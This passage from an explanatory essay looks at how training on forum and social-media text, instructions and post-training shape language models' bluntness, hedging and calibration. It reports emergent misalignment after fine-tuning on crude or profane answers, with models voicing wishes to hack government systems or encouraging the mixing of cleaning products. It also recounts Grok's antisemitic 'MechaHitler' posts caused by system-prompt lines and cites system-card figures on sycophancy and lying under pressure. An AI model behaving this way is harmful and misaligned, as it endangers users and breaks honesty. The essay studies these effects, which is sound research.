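| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on filtered web pages (C4) hurt reasoning about half as much as training on short, popular posts did, and raised risk about half as much. Erosion therefore accounts for a large part of these two results. It explains much less of the decline on long texts, where the model lost under 4 points after training on C4 and 23 after training on the popular posts.

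The random sample is the closest thing here to unfiltered text from X. It hurt reasoning no more than the filtered web pages did, but it made the model worse at handling long texts and more willing to follow harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include personality scores, so we can't tell whether C4 would have raised Llama's psychopathy score as much as the control posts did.

The researchers also measured the effects of popularity and length separately. Popular posts of any length lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, while short posts lowered it by 10 points compared with long ones. Length had the larger effect on safety, with short posts raising the risk score by 28.6 points and popular posts raising it by only 6.4. Filtering out popular posts might therefore protect a model's reasoning but leave most of the safety problem in place.

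The size of the effect can depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When the team cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the gap between control and junk on long texts shrank from 19 points to 4, but the gap on the science questions, answered this time without written steps, barely changed. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, lost 5 points on the same questions after training on junk. The team reported no control run for it, so some of that loss may also come from continued training itself, whatever the text.

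No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. In the nearest independent check, *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and Schneider-Kamp (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen assistant on posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents write to one another. The assistant's truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187, but training on an equal amount of Reddit text caused a similar fall. Brach and colleagues conclude that such studies need control baselines. Their result is a good reason to put more weight on the comparison with C4 than on the comparison between the original Llama and the junk-trained one.

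### Attempts to repair the damage

Xing and colleagues first tried to repair the junk-trained Llama's reasoning without retraining the model, by giving it a critique of its answer and asking for a new answer. When Llama wrote its own critiques, it skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, Llama's step-skipping fell to about its original level after six rounds. So Llama could still write out its reasoning when prompted, and any hedges that had disappeared along with the reasoning might return too. The improvement in its answers is harder to credit to Llama, because GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic.

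More training repaired only part of the damage. Continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 helped less than additional instruction tuning did. The most intensive repair used all of Alpaca, about 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Llama was still worse than the original afterward, though the gap shrank from about 20 points to 17.3 on reasoning, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on risk.

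The team concludes that the model had deeply internalised the damage. That may be true, but Alpaca is also a weak dataset for repairing it. Meta had post-trained Llama much more thoroughly, and training on many simpler examples might have lowered even an undamaged model's scores, as training on C4 did. Training the original Llama on the same 50,000 examples would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the junk and how much from the attempted repair.

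These repairs were also tested on ability and safety, so the results don't show whether the personality changes lasted. *Alignment Pretraining* measured psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism before and after post-training, which removed most of the earlier text's effect on those scores.

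## Fine-tuning on Reddit replies and crude text

In the experiment with posts from X, the junk posts differed from the control posts in several ways at once. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on different combinations of reply types. They did not count hedges, but their results help separate directness from hostility.

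### Replies to toxic comments

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or abusive message and is meant to make the conversation more civil. Cima and colleagues collected 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit. They asked a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, already trained to follow instructions, to answer each comment as a moderator would, briefly and "in a respectful manner".

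They fine-tuned copies of the model on one or more of three datasets. The first, MultiCONAN, has 500 curated pairs of hateful messages and counterarguments. The second has 2,974 toxic Reddit comments, each with a reply written as an intervention. The third has several thousand ordinary comments and replies from the same five communities. An automated rater scored 19.4% of the ordinary Reddit pairs as toxic, compared with 5.0% of the curated pairs and 1.5% of the interventions. In some of the 36 configurations, the prompt also included earlier messages from the thread or information about the user.

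The researchers checked each reply for "moderative framing", or signs that the writer is acting as a moderator. They counted a reply as "unframed" if it had no instruction or request addressed to "you", no explicit appeal to a norm such as respect, and no opening command. The original model's replies typically acknowledged the user's feelings, then asked for kindness and constructive dialogue. A fine-tuned copy answered a comment about a political slogan with "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

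The second reply is more direct because it states the disagreement without a courteous preamble, but it still contains a hedge. A blunt order such as "Delete this" would count as framed. Cima and colleagues print six faulty replies from fine-tuned models, and four of them contain "I think" or "I don't think", so a model can lose its diplomatic manner and still hedge. They chose these examples to illustrate different faults, so we can't use them to estimate how often the models hedged.

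### Separating directness from hostility

The table compares three versions of the model that saw only the toxic comment and the instructions.

| Fine-tuning data | Unframed replies | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Curated arguments | 82.8% | 0.8% |
| Curated arguments and ordinary Reddit replies | 80.5% | 13.3% |

Fine-tuning on the curated arguments removed the framing from most replies, and only 1 of 128 replies was toxic. Adding Reddit replies to the training data barely changed how often the framing appeared but raised the number of toxic replies to 17.

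To use the other configurations as well, Cima and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each dataset as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If $p_0$ is the probability of an unframed reply without a dataset and $p_1$ is the probability with it, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

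If 50 out of 100 replies are unframed without the dataset, the odds of an unframed reply are 1. An odds ratio of 2.1 raises the odds to 2.1, or about 68 unframed replies out of 100, and an odds ratio of 7.3 raises the number to about 88. The size of the increase also depends on the starting number. If only 10 replies were unframed without the dataset, an odds ratio of 2.1 would raise the number to about 19.

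The estimated odds ratio for losing the framing was 7.3 for the curated arguments and 2.1 for the Reddit replies. The interventions had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.9). The Reddit replies had an odds ratio of 4.7 for toxicity.

Directness and hostility can therefore come from different data. The curated arguments rebut a hateful message without addressing its author, so a model that copies them would be unlikely to ask anyone to be kind. Ordinary Reddit replies also don't sound like a moderator's, but they include insults. A developer who removed every toxic post from the training data could still end up with a much more direct model.

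Cima and colleagues never used the Reddit replies without the curated arguments, so their estimates for Reddit measure only the replies' added effect on a model that has already lost most of its framing. Reddit replies might remove more framing from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

Some of the loss may also come from fine-tuning in general. When shown the user's earlier comments, the model trained only on interventions gave unframed replies 35.9% of the time, while the original model gave none with the same prompt. Either many of the interventions lack framing themselves, or further training reduces it.

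The average toxicity scores complicate the odds ratio result. The model trained on curated arguments and interventions had a higher average (0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the one trained on curated arguments and Reddit replies (0.176), even though the interventions were the least toxic of the three datasets. The model may have learned to name the offensive language it was objecting to, which an automated rater could mistake for abuse.

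Cima and colleagues gave the same instructions, thread and user history to the original model and to a copy trained on the curated arguments and Reddit replies. The original framed all 128 replies and the copy framed only 12, so the prompt does not explain the loss of framing. The fine-tuned models also did not become toxic by imitating the user they were answering, because models trained on Reddit replies wrote toxic responses 9.9% of the time without the user's earlier comments and 7.6% with them.

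Fine-tuning also cut the average reply from 73 tokens to 17. Shorter replies have less room for hedges, as did the answers that skipped their reasoning after training on X posts. But 82% of the fine-tuned models' longer replies also lacked the framing, so length doesn't explain its absence.

Nearly 4,800 people rated a sample of the replies. On average, they found the fine-tuned models' replies more human but less persuasive and less truthful. The questionnaire defined "truthful" as honest and sincere, so a more direct manner did not make these replies seem more honest. Raters agreed with one another hardly more than they would by chance, so the averages are a rough guide at best.

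### Political arguments from Reddit and Twitter

An earlier study, Churina and Jaidka's *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance* (2024), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on political posts from a collection labelled for justification, reciprocity and incivility. Justification means giving reasons based on facts or personal experience. Reciprocity means asking a genuine question or inviting a response. Incivility covers abuse, racism, threats and exaggeration. Twitter posts gave justifications more often than Reddit posts (64% against 30%), but the posts that did so were also more often uncivil (21% against 15%).

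These labels describe the training posts. Churina and Jaidka assessed the models' output with automated scores for respect, compassion, curiosity, affinity and toxicity. Real Reddit posts had an average toxicity of 0.18. GPT-3.5 came close to that after fine-tuning on such posts, scoring 0.21, but scored only 0.06 when given a few examples in its prompt instead. When the researchers asked for politeness in the prompt, the output became long, formal and robotic.

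The model trained on Reddit and Twitter posts together had a toxicity of 0.18, slightly below that of the Reddit-only model. That is weak support for the idea that Twitter text is worse for a model's tone, and the main results include no model fine-tuned on Twitter posts alone. Churina and Jaidka also prepared a version of the data without uncivil posts, but they report results for it only from prompted models, so we can't tell how filtering would have affected a fine-tuned one.

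Appeals to outside authority come closer to measuring assertiveness. In a sample of arguments, people made 10 such appeals, the fine-tuned model made 4, and the model prompted without examples made none. Training on posts may teach a model to back up its claims as posters do, but these counts are too small to establish that.

### How closely models match real posts

Forum text can affect a model's tone only as far as the model learns that tone. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine open models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from real ones. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier could only guess, and its accuracy would be 50%.

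When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's past replies to the prompt lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some assistants harder to detect but made several base models easier to detect. After the researchers' best efforts, the classifier still identified the models' replies with 70% to 80% accuracy.

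The models learned to use hashtags and emojis more easily than they learned to match people's emotional tone. Even after the best adjustments, toxicity was among the three most useful features for distinguishing the models' text from people's on both X and Reddit. The models could have been either too mild or too harsh, since a classifier could detect either. Pagan and colleagues included the number of hedge words among the classifier's features, but they emphasise differences in toxicity, emotion and word length.

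Base models were generally harder to detect than assistants, which suggests that post-training gives models a style that exposure to posts does not fully remove. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than much smaller models.

A model could also learn a forum's tone without learning its users' opinions. On Bluesky, the adjustments that made replies harder to detect as machine-written lowered their similarity in meaning to the real replies from 0.34 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical.

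### Crude but harmless answers

Training on crude text might also change behaviour that has nothing to do with crudeness. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely, as in the experiments with insecure code. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bostock (2025) tested whether training on harmless answers about excrement would have the same effect.

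Anthropic's Claude wrote 200 crude but correct answers to questions, such as "Dog poo" for something you might find on a pavement. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on them and then asked it eight open-ended questions 200 times each. Most replies were harmless, but in a few the model said it wanted to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products. A control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same 200 questions, gave harmful replies less often.

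The control shows that fine-tuning on those questions was not enough to cause the misbehaviour. But the scatological answers were much less predictable to the original model, with a starting loss of about 6, compared with 3 for the ordinary answers. Both losses fell to about 1, so training on the scatological answers changed the model more, and that larger change may have caused some of the misbehaviour.

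A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), casts doubt on that explanation. It kept the theme but rewrote the answers in mystical language, describing excrement on the pavement and the person walking past as the same awareness. The starting loss was even higher, at about 7, yet the model gave notably fewer harmful replies. The wording may matter more than the topic, although each version was a single small experiment.

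Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the original experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. They classed 47 of 1,039 coherent replies as misaligned, or 4.5%. The figure ranged from 3.2% to 7.2% depending on which model judged the replies and how they applied its scores. They conclude that they can't tell from the result whether the cause is a change of persona, eroded safety training or a loss of ability. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiments, pointed out under Bostock's post that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce rates of 1% to 2% on these questions.

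Ordinary human writing, including forum posts that aren't crude, may have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 updates on harmless text written by people.

Two 2026 papers give good reasons not to generalise from one model and eight questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently when researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, reports that models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in very different ways. Its 3,202-item test measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, but hedging is not one of them.

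Bostock's answers are also a poor test of crude tone, since "A doctor might order a stool sample" is a polite sentence. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025) describes a more relevant experiment. Its author took factual answers about Wikipedia topics and had a model add swearing without changing the facts. Two models then screened out answers with other problems, leaving about 2,000. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these and trained a comparison model on the polite originals.

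The resulting model swore, was less coherent and behaved like a gruff person in ways the training answers had not shown. It made selfish wishes and, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed radical left-wing policies. The author read the worst-rated replies and judged far fewer of them malicious than expected from the automated scores, though the comparison model produced no malicious replies at all. The automated judge marked replies down for swearing even after the author told it not to, so researchers running similar studies may mistake a coarse tone for bad intentions.

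Speaker inference could explain this wider change, but so could copying, and neither requires the model to become more certain. The author didn't count hedges, but in one profane reply the model turns down a wish with "I don't think I can do this", and in another it sets a deadline of a year, "or maybe two at the most".

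## Grok and the part played by instructions

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training text themselves, so they could compare models that differed in little else. Nobody outside xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can do that with Grok, the chatbot it built for X. Grok is the best-known blunt chatbot with a link to social-media text. Musk has promoted its manner since he announced it in November 2023, when he said it had "a little humor in its responses" and shared a screenshot in which it sarcastically agreed to supply a cocaine recipe (Fortune, 2023). He later advertised it as the most "based" (slang for speaking without fear of giving offence) chatbot, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

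### What xAI has disclosed about training

Grok's replies included jokes before X acknowledged any pretraining on its users' posts. X stated on a support page that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data" and was trained on public internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and on data checked by human reviewers. The technology site Thurrott quoted that page in July 2024, by which time X was using public posts for training and fine-tuning. Grok's tone at launch therefore probably came from its instructions or its post-training, although the first model's training data presumably included some tweets, since web pages often quote them.

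X now uses users' posts by default to train and fine-tune Grok. Users have been able to opt out since July 16, 2024, according to Switzerland's data protection authority, the FDPIC.

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, gives more detail in its European Union disclosure, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on August 12, 2026. The company reports that the model's training text exceeds ten trillion tokens and includes posts from X, scientific text, legal documents and source code. The July version listed "social media posts" without naming X.

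The disclosure doesn't give the share of training data that came from X posts, so the idea that Grok learned mostly from X is an assumption. The idea that it learned from raw posts conflicts with the company's statement that it filtered the data "for quality and safety", though that phrase could describe a light filter or a strict one. It is also unclear whether Grok was trained on posts only as documents to continue or also as replies to imitate, which could make a large difference to its tone.

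### Posts that Grok reads while answering

Grok can also read posts without training on them. X explains on its help page that Grok decides for each question whether to search public posts and the web, and describes this separately from the use of posts in training. When a user tags @grok in a conversation on X, the model can also receive the posts it is replying to. The probability of a reply is then

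$$P_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{system prompt},\ \text{thread},\ \text{search results}).$$

Training sets a model's parameters. A chatbot also receives standing instructions, called the system prompt, before it answers. Changing those instructions, the thread or the search results can change the reply without changing the parameters. Because a language model predicts likely continuations, a hostile thread can make a hostile reply more probable even if the model never trained on posts from X.

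xAI described a clear case of this in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about an earlier version of Grok and gave the name "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that xAI responded by changing the prompt. One new line told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

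### The July 2025 posts

The meme came from an episode a week earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces that episode to June, when Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in Grok's training. Many of the replies were false. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

Over that holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday, July 7, and adds that the claims had to be substantiated.

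xAI attributed the offensive posts to another change, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 to code that helps assemble the @grok bot's instructions. The update added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The next day, Grok responded to a troll account with a Jewish surname by repeating an antisemitic meme. It also recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

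Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published a fuller explanation on July 12, which Willison reproduced. The company had run ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter, and blamed three instructions:

- Grok should speak frankly, even if that offends "politically correct" people.
- Grok should pick up a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its reply.
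- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI found that these lines led Grok to voice unethical opinions for the sake of engagement and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It singled out the instruction to match a post's tone, which had made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused. This is copying from the context, and needs no new training.

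xAI then deleted the old instructions and reran the posts and threads that had produced the replies, to confirm that it had fixed the problem. It did not publish the results. Outsiders couldn't easily check the explanation either, because the line about giving offence did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, as Willison pointed out. That fits xAI's account of leftover code, but it also means that the public record had left out instructions the bot was using.

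Grok's later behaviour on X can't confirm the explanation, because xAI changed several things at almost the same time. According to The Decoder, it removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt but left a similar permission in Grok 4's. It also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9. Only the unpublished ablations tested the old instructions separately from these other changes.

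### Can instructions explain the tone?

xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying model and did not affect its other services that used Grok models. If that is right, Grok's tone changed drastically overnight while its training stayed the same, and the same parameters produced an ordinary assistant in one service and an abusive bot in another. Anyone who attributes Grok's manner to X posts in its training needs to explain that difference.

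Instructions also seem to have caused an earlier incident in May, when Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The change affected the topic of the replies more than their tone.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, predicted that a fix would probably require retraining and called prompt changes "Band-Aids", as quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. She suspected that the misbehaving bot was an early release of Grok 4. xAI's later account contradicts that, but the company has not said whether it trained Grok on the statements Musk collected in June. Such training could have made the model more likely to misbehave once the old instructions returned.

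A broader objection is that instructions can only bring out a way of writing the model has already learned. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have picked up the antisemitic meme from its training text or from posts it was reading. The prompts for Grok's optional personas also rely on earlier learning. 404 Media found one for a "crazy conspiracist" that includes the words "You spend a lot of time on 4chan". That instruction would have little effect on a model that had never learned how 4chan users write.

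The objection is correct, but posts from X may not have been necessary. Any large web crawl contains insults, conspiracy theories and descriptions of 4chan. Even the OLMo model trained on filtered web pages with no 4chan text produced fairly toxic continuations of prompts about minority groups. Most large models have probably learned enough to imitate an abusive poster, and their post-training normally keeps them from doing so.

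Training on posts could still affect how strongly a model responds to an instruction. In the OLMo experiment, a polite prompt reduced toxicity more in the model trained on 10% 4chan text than in the one trained on none. Grok might respond more strongly than rival assistants to a line about giving offence because it has learned from more social-media text. Giving Grok and several rivals the three blamed lines and the same threads would show whether it does respond more strongly.

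A stronger reaction in Grok could also come from post-training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit that used system prompts encouraging misuse. Grok 4 broke the rules in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributes the increase to better instruction following. A model that follows its system prompt more closely will be blunter when instructed to be blunt, whatever its pretraining text.

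The July episode also provides little evidence about hedging. The old prompt included both the lines that xAI blamed, which encouraged offensive opinions, and an instruction for Grok to make its uncertainty clear when guessing and give reasons for the guess.

Grok's offensive replies varied in how certain they sounded. When it recommended Hitler in July, it added the booster "no question". In May, it had said it was "skeptical" of the established number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, although doubt was not justified. Its replies about South Africa described the false claim of genocide as "highly debated" and used the phrase "some argue". The May replies would seem more cautious than the July one if judged by the number of hedges, but they also misled readers.

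### Grok's stated tone in 2026

The company's description of Grok has become less colourful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI was presenting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot, while Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), system prompts steer the model toward honesty and truth-seeking without making it refuse harmless requests. The card does not mention bluntness. An instruction to seek the truth could reduce hedging if a model uses hedges to avoid awkward facts, or increase it if the evidence is uncertain.

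SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 to developers and office users first and planned to add it to X later. In August it released Grok 4.6, a version of Grok 4.5 with further post-training, partly on records of programmers' work in the coding tool Cursor. Users can also change Grok's manner, since xAI tells customers they can ask for any conversational style. "Grok's tone" can therefore mean the tone of a coding assistant, a persona or the bot on X, and these can differ even when the model is the same.

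### Measurements of Grok's confidence

xAI has measured Grok's calibration, though only against earlier versions of Grok. For the Grok 4.20 card, it used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and asked the model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

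The symbols mean the same as in the formula for expected calibration error (ECE). Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight, so the 20 answers in the earlier example, which had an ECE of 0.05, would have an RMS error of about 0.07.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, one agent | Grok 4.20, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Contradicted its own beliefs under pressure to lie | 43% | 27% | Not reported |
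| Changed its answer after a misleading hint | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Answered differently depending on the user's opinion | 36% | 35% | 38% |

Grok 4's calibration error of 0.58 is very large, and Grok 4.20 cut it by about two-thirds. xAI lists overconfidence among the harmful tendencies it penalises in training, which probably explains some of the improvement. Higher accuracy could also explain some of it. If the model's stated confidence had stayed the same, its accuracy would have had to rise by roughly 39 percentage points to account for the whole drop, and the card does not give either version's accuracy.

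The drop from 0.58 to 0.19 shows how much calibration can vary between models from a developer that uses posts from X. It doesn't show how often Grok hedges in conversation, because the test required a number.

The Grok 4.5 card compares the model with rivals on false claims. When answering requests for information, Grok 4.5 made unsupported claims in 0.98% of cases, compared with 1.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It also scored 84% on an internal test of whether a coding agent honestly reports its work, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65% and Opus 4.8 at 59%. Like TruthfulQA scores, these results don't show whether Grok's answers were blunt or cautious.

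Neither card includes a count of hedges or a comparison of Grok's calibration with that of another company's assistant, and there may be no published comparison elsewhere. Researchers could make one without xAI's help, because SpaceXAI sells direct access to Grok 4.5. They could give Grok and its rivals the same factual questions and neutral instructions, with live search turned off, and count the hedges, boosters and plain statements in the answers. Repeating the test with the three lines from July 2025 would show how much of any difference instructions alone can produce.

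## What later training does to hedging

xAI changed Grok's tone overnight by changing its instructions, but a chatbot also has a default tone, which developers shape in post-training. This suggests a rival to the popular claim about forum text: how much an assistant hedges may depend mostly on what its developer rewarded, whatever text it learned from first.

Researchers can test this explanation without training a new model. Several developers publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so anyone can compare the two.

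### Hedges before and after preference training

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine assistants from 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, on 284 multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of the answers had a marker of certainty (a booster) or doubt (a hedge). The rest were plain statements, such as "The answer is (A)". The team then tried 48 other prompts, most of which asked the model to say how certain it was. On average, 20% of these answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge.

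To find out where the preference for boosters came from, the team gave the same prompts to earlier versions of the models. OpenAI had released GPT-3 as a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

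The base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than boosters, but the RLHF version used more boosters. Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal between the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, although the smallest chat model still used more hedges.

The GPT-3 result suggests that preference training reversed the pattern, because fine-tuning on example answers had not. But OpenAI did not release the three versions as a controlled experiment, and they may differ in other ways. Base models may also respond differently when asked to state their certainty.

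The base models, which are the versions closest to web text, hedged more than they boosted, which fits poorly with the popular claim. Stack Exchange answers showed a similar pattern, with hedges about four times as common as boosters. The comparison shows that a model can have a habit of hedging after pretraining and lose it later, but it can't show the effect of filtering, because OpenAI and Meta had both filtered their training text to some degree.

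### What reward models penalise

Zhou and colleagues also examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They had it score 183 questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", so the scores reflect the wording and not the facts. They then counted hedges and boosters in four collections of comparisons used to train the reward model.

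| Wording | Average reward score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Booster | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Reward scores have no natural unit, but the usual training method turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people would prefer text $A$ to text $B$:

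$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. For the average scores in the table, the formula predicts that people would choose a plain opening over a hedged one 99.7% of the time, and over a boosted one 96% of the time.

People's choices were much less one-sided than the reward model's scores. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones, so they did not prefer certainty for its own sake. The reward model seems to have exaggerated a slight preference, though it was scoring openings with no answer after them, which is unusual.

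The nine assistants may have given so many plain statements because their developers used reward models with similar preferences. "I'm certain it's" scored well below the plain version, so training with such a model would also discourage boosters, though less strongly than hedges. Boosters outnumbered hedges in a test where most prompts asked for some expression of certainty.

The slight human preference against hedges in the four collections may reflect a dislike of mistakes rather than of hedging. In the multiple-choice test, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53% of the time, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more of the hedged answers. This could explain the human choices if hedged texts in the four collections were also wrong more often.

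In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty by keeping the answer the same and changing only the wording. They compared the scores that five reward models gave to "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". One was the OpenAssistant model, and the other four were close to the best available. A good reward model should score a correct plain answer highest, followed by a correct hedged answer, a wrong hedged answer and a wrong plain answer.

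All five models wrongly preferred an unhedged wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy in identifying it by 22.6% on average. The bias therefore persists in modern reward models, and lower-quality hedged answers can't explain it. The test used only one hedging phrase, which expresses doubt twice, so a lighter hedge such as "probably" might have a smaller effect.

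Developers can reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from plain wording, then removed it, much as abliteration removes refusals. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, which their general bias against hedges had obscured.

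The direction of the bias also depends on the examples. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on comparisons in which the preferred answer was usually the more hedged one. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), the link between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging between two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and contained more exclamation marks, so the model may have learned to prefer a chattier style. Either way, preference training could make an assistant hedge more if its raters or their instructions favoured hedging.

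### Confidence before and after post-training

Losing hedges would do no harm if the models' confidence had also come to match their accuracy more closely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on six open models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They treated the probability a model gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that option, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from these probabilities.

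Earlier studies compared base models with assistants in their normal chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's, so both the training and the format differed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the post-trained model received the same plain prompt as the base model.

| ECE (lower is better) | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
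|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The models also became more accurate, by about 4 percentage points, so they hadn't lost knowledge. Training and format contributed almost equally in Llama 3.1 8B, while the format made hardly any difference in Qwen3 4B. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.05 in the larger Llama to 0.36 in the smaller Gemma, which suggests that it depends on how each developer post-trains its models.

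Users see only a model's words, not these probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to choose a confidence label from "very low" to "very high", the base models had an average ECE of 0.34, and the post-trained models in chat format averaged 0.50. The base models' words were therefore badly calibrated even though their probabilities were well calibrated, and post-training made the words worse. A developer could not restore good hedging simply by preserving the base model's habits.

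The team also found that models have more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, showed the same bias, of 8 to 22 points.

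The team inserted all four options in turn, so the answers in the assistant's part were not really the model's choices. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. They totalled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about answers they seemed to have given.

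This bias could affect any chatbot in ordinary use, since its answers always appear in its own turns. It might make a model less willing to qualify or withdraw what it just wrote, even if its training text was full of people doing so. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence directly and did not count hedges in normal replies.

Fine-tuning on examples has a less predictable effect. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and calculated confidence in twelve ways. Calibration got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and method, and better in 104. They measured whether a model's more confident outputs were also its better ones, so a model that became equally overconfident about everything would have kept the same score. Their result is compatible with the rise in ECE, but it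 gives good reason not to assume that all later training damages calibration.

### Complaints about too much hedging

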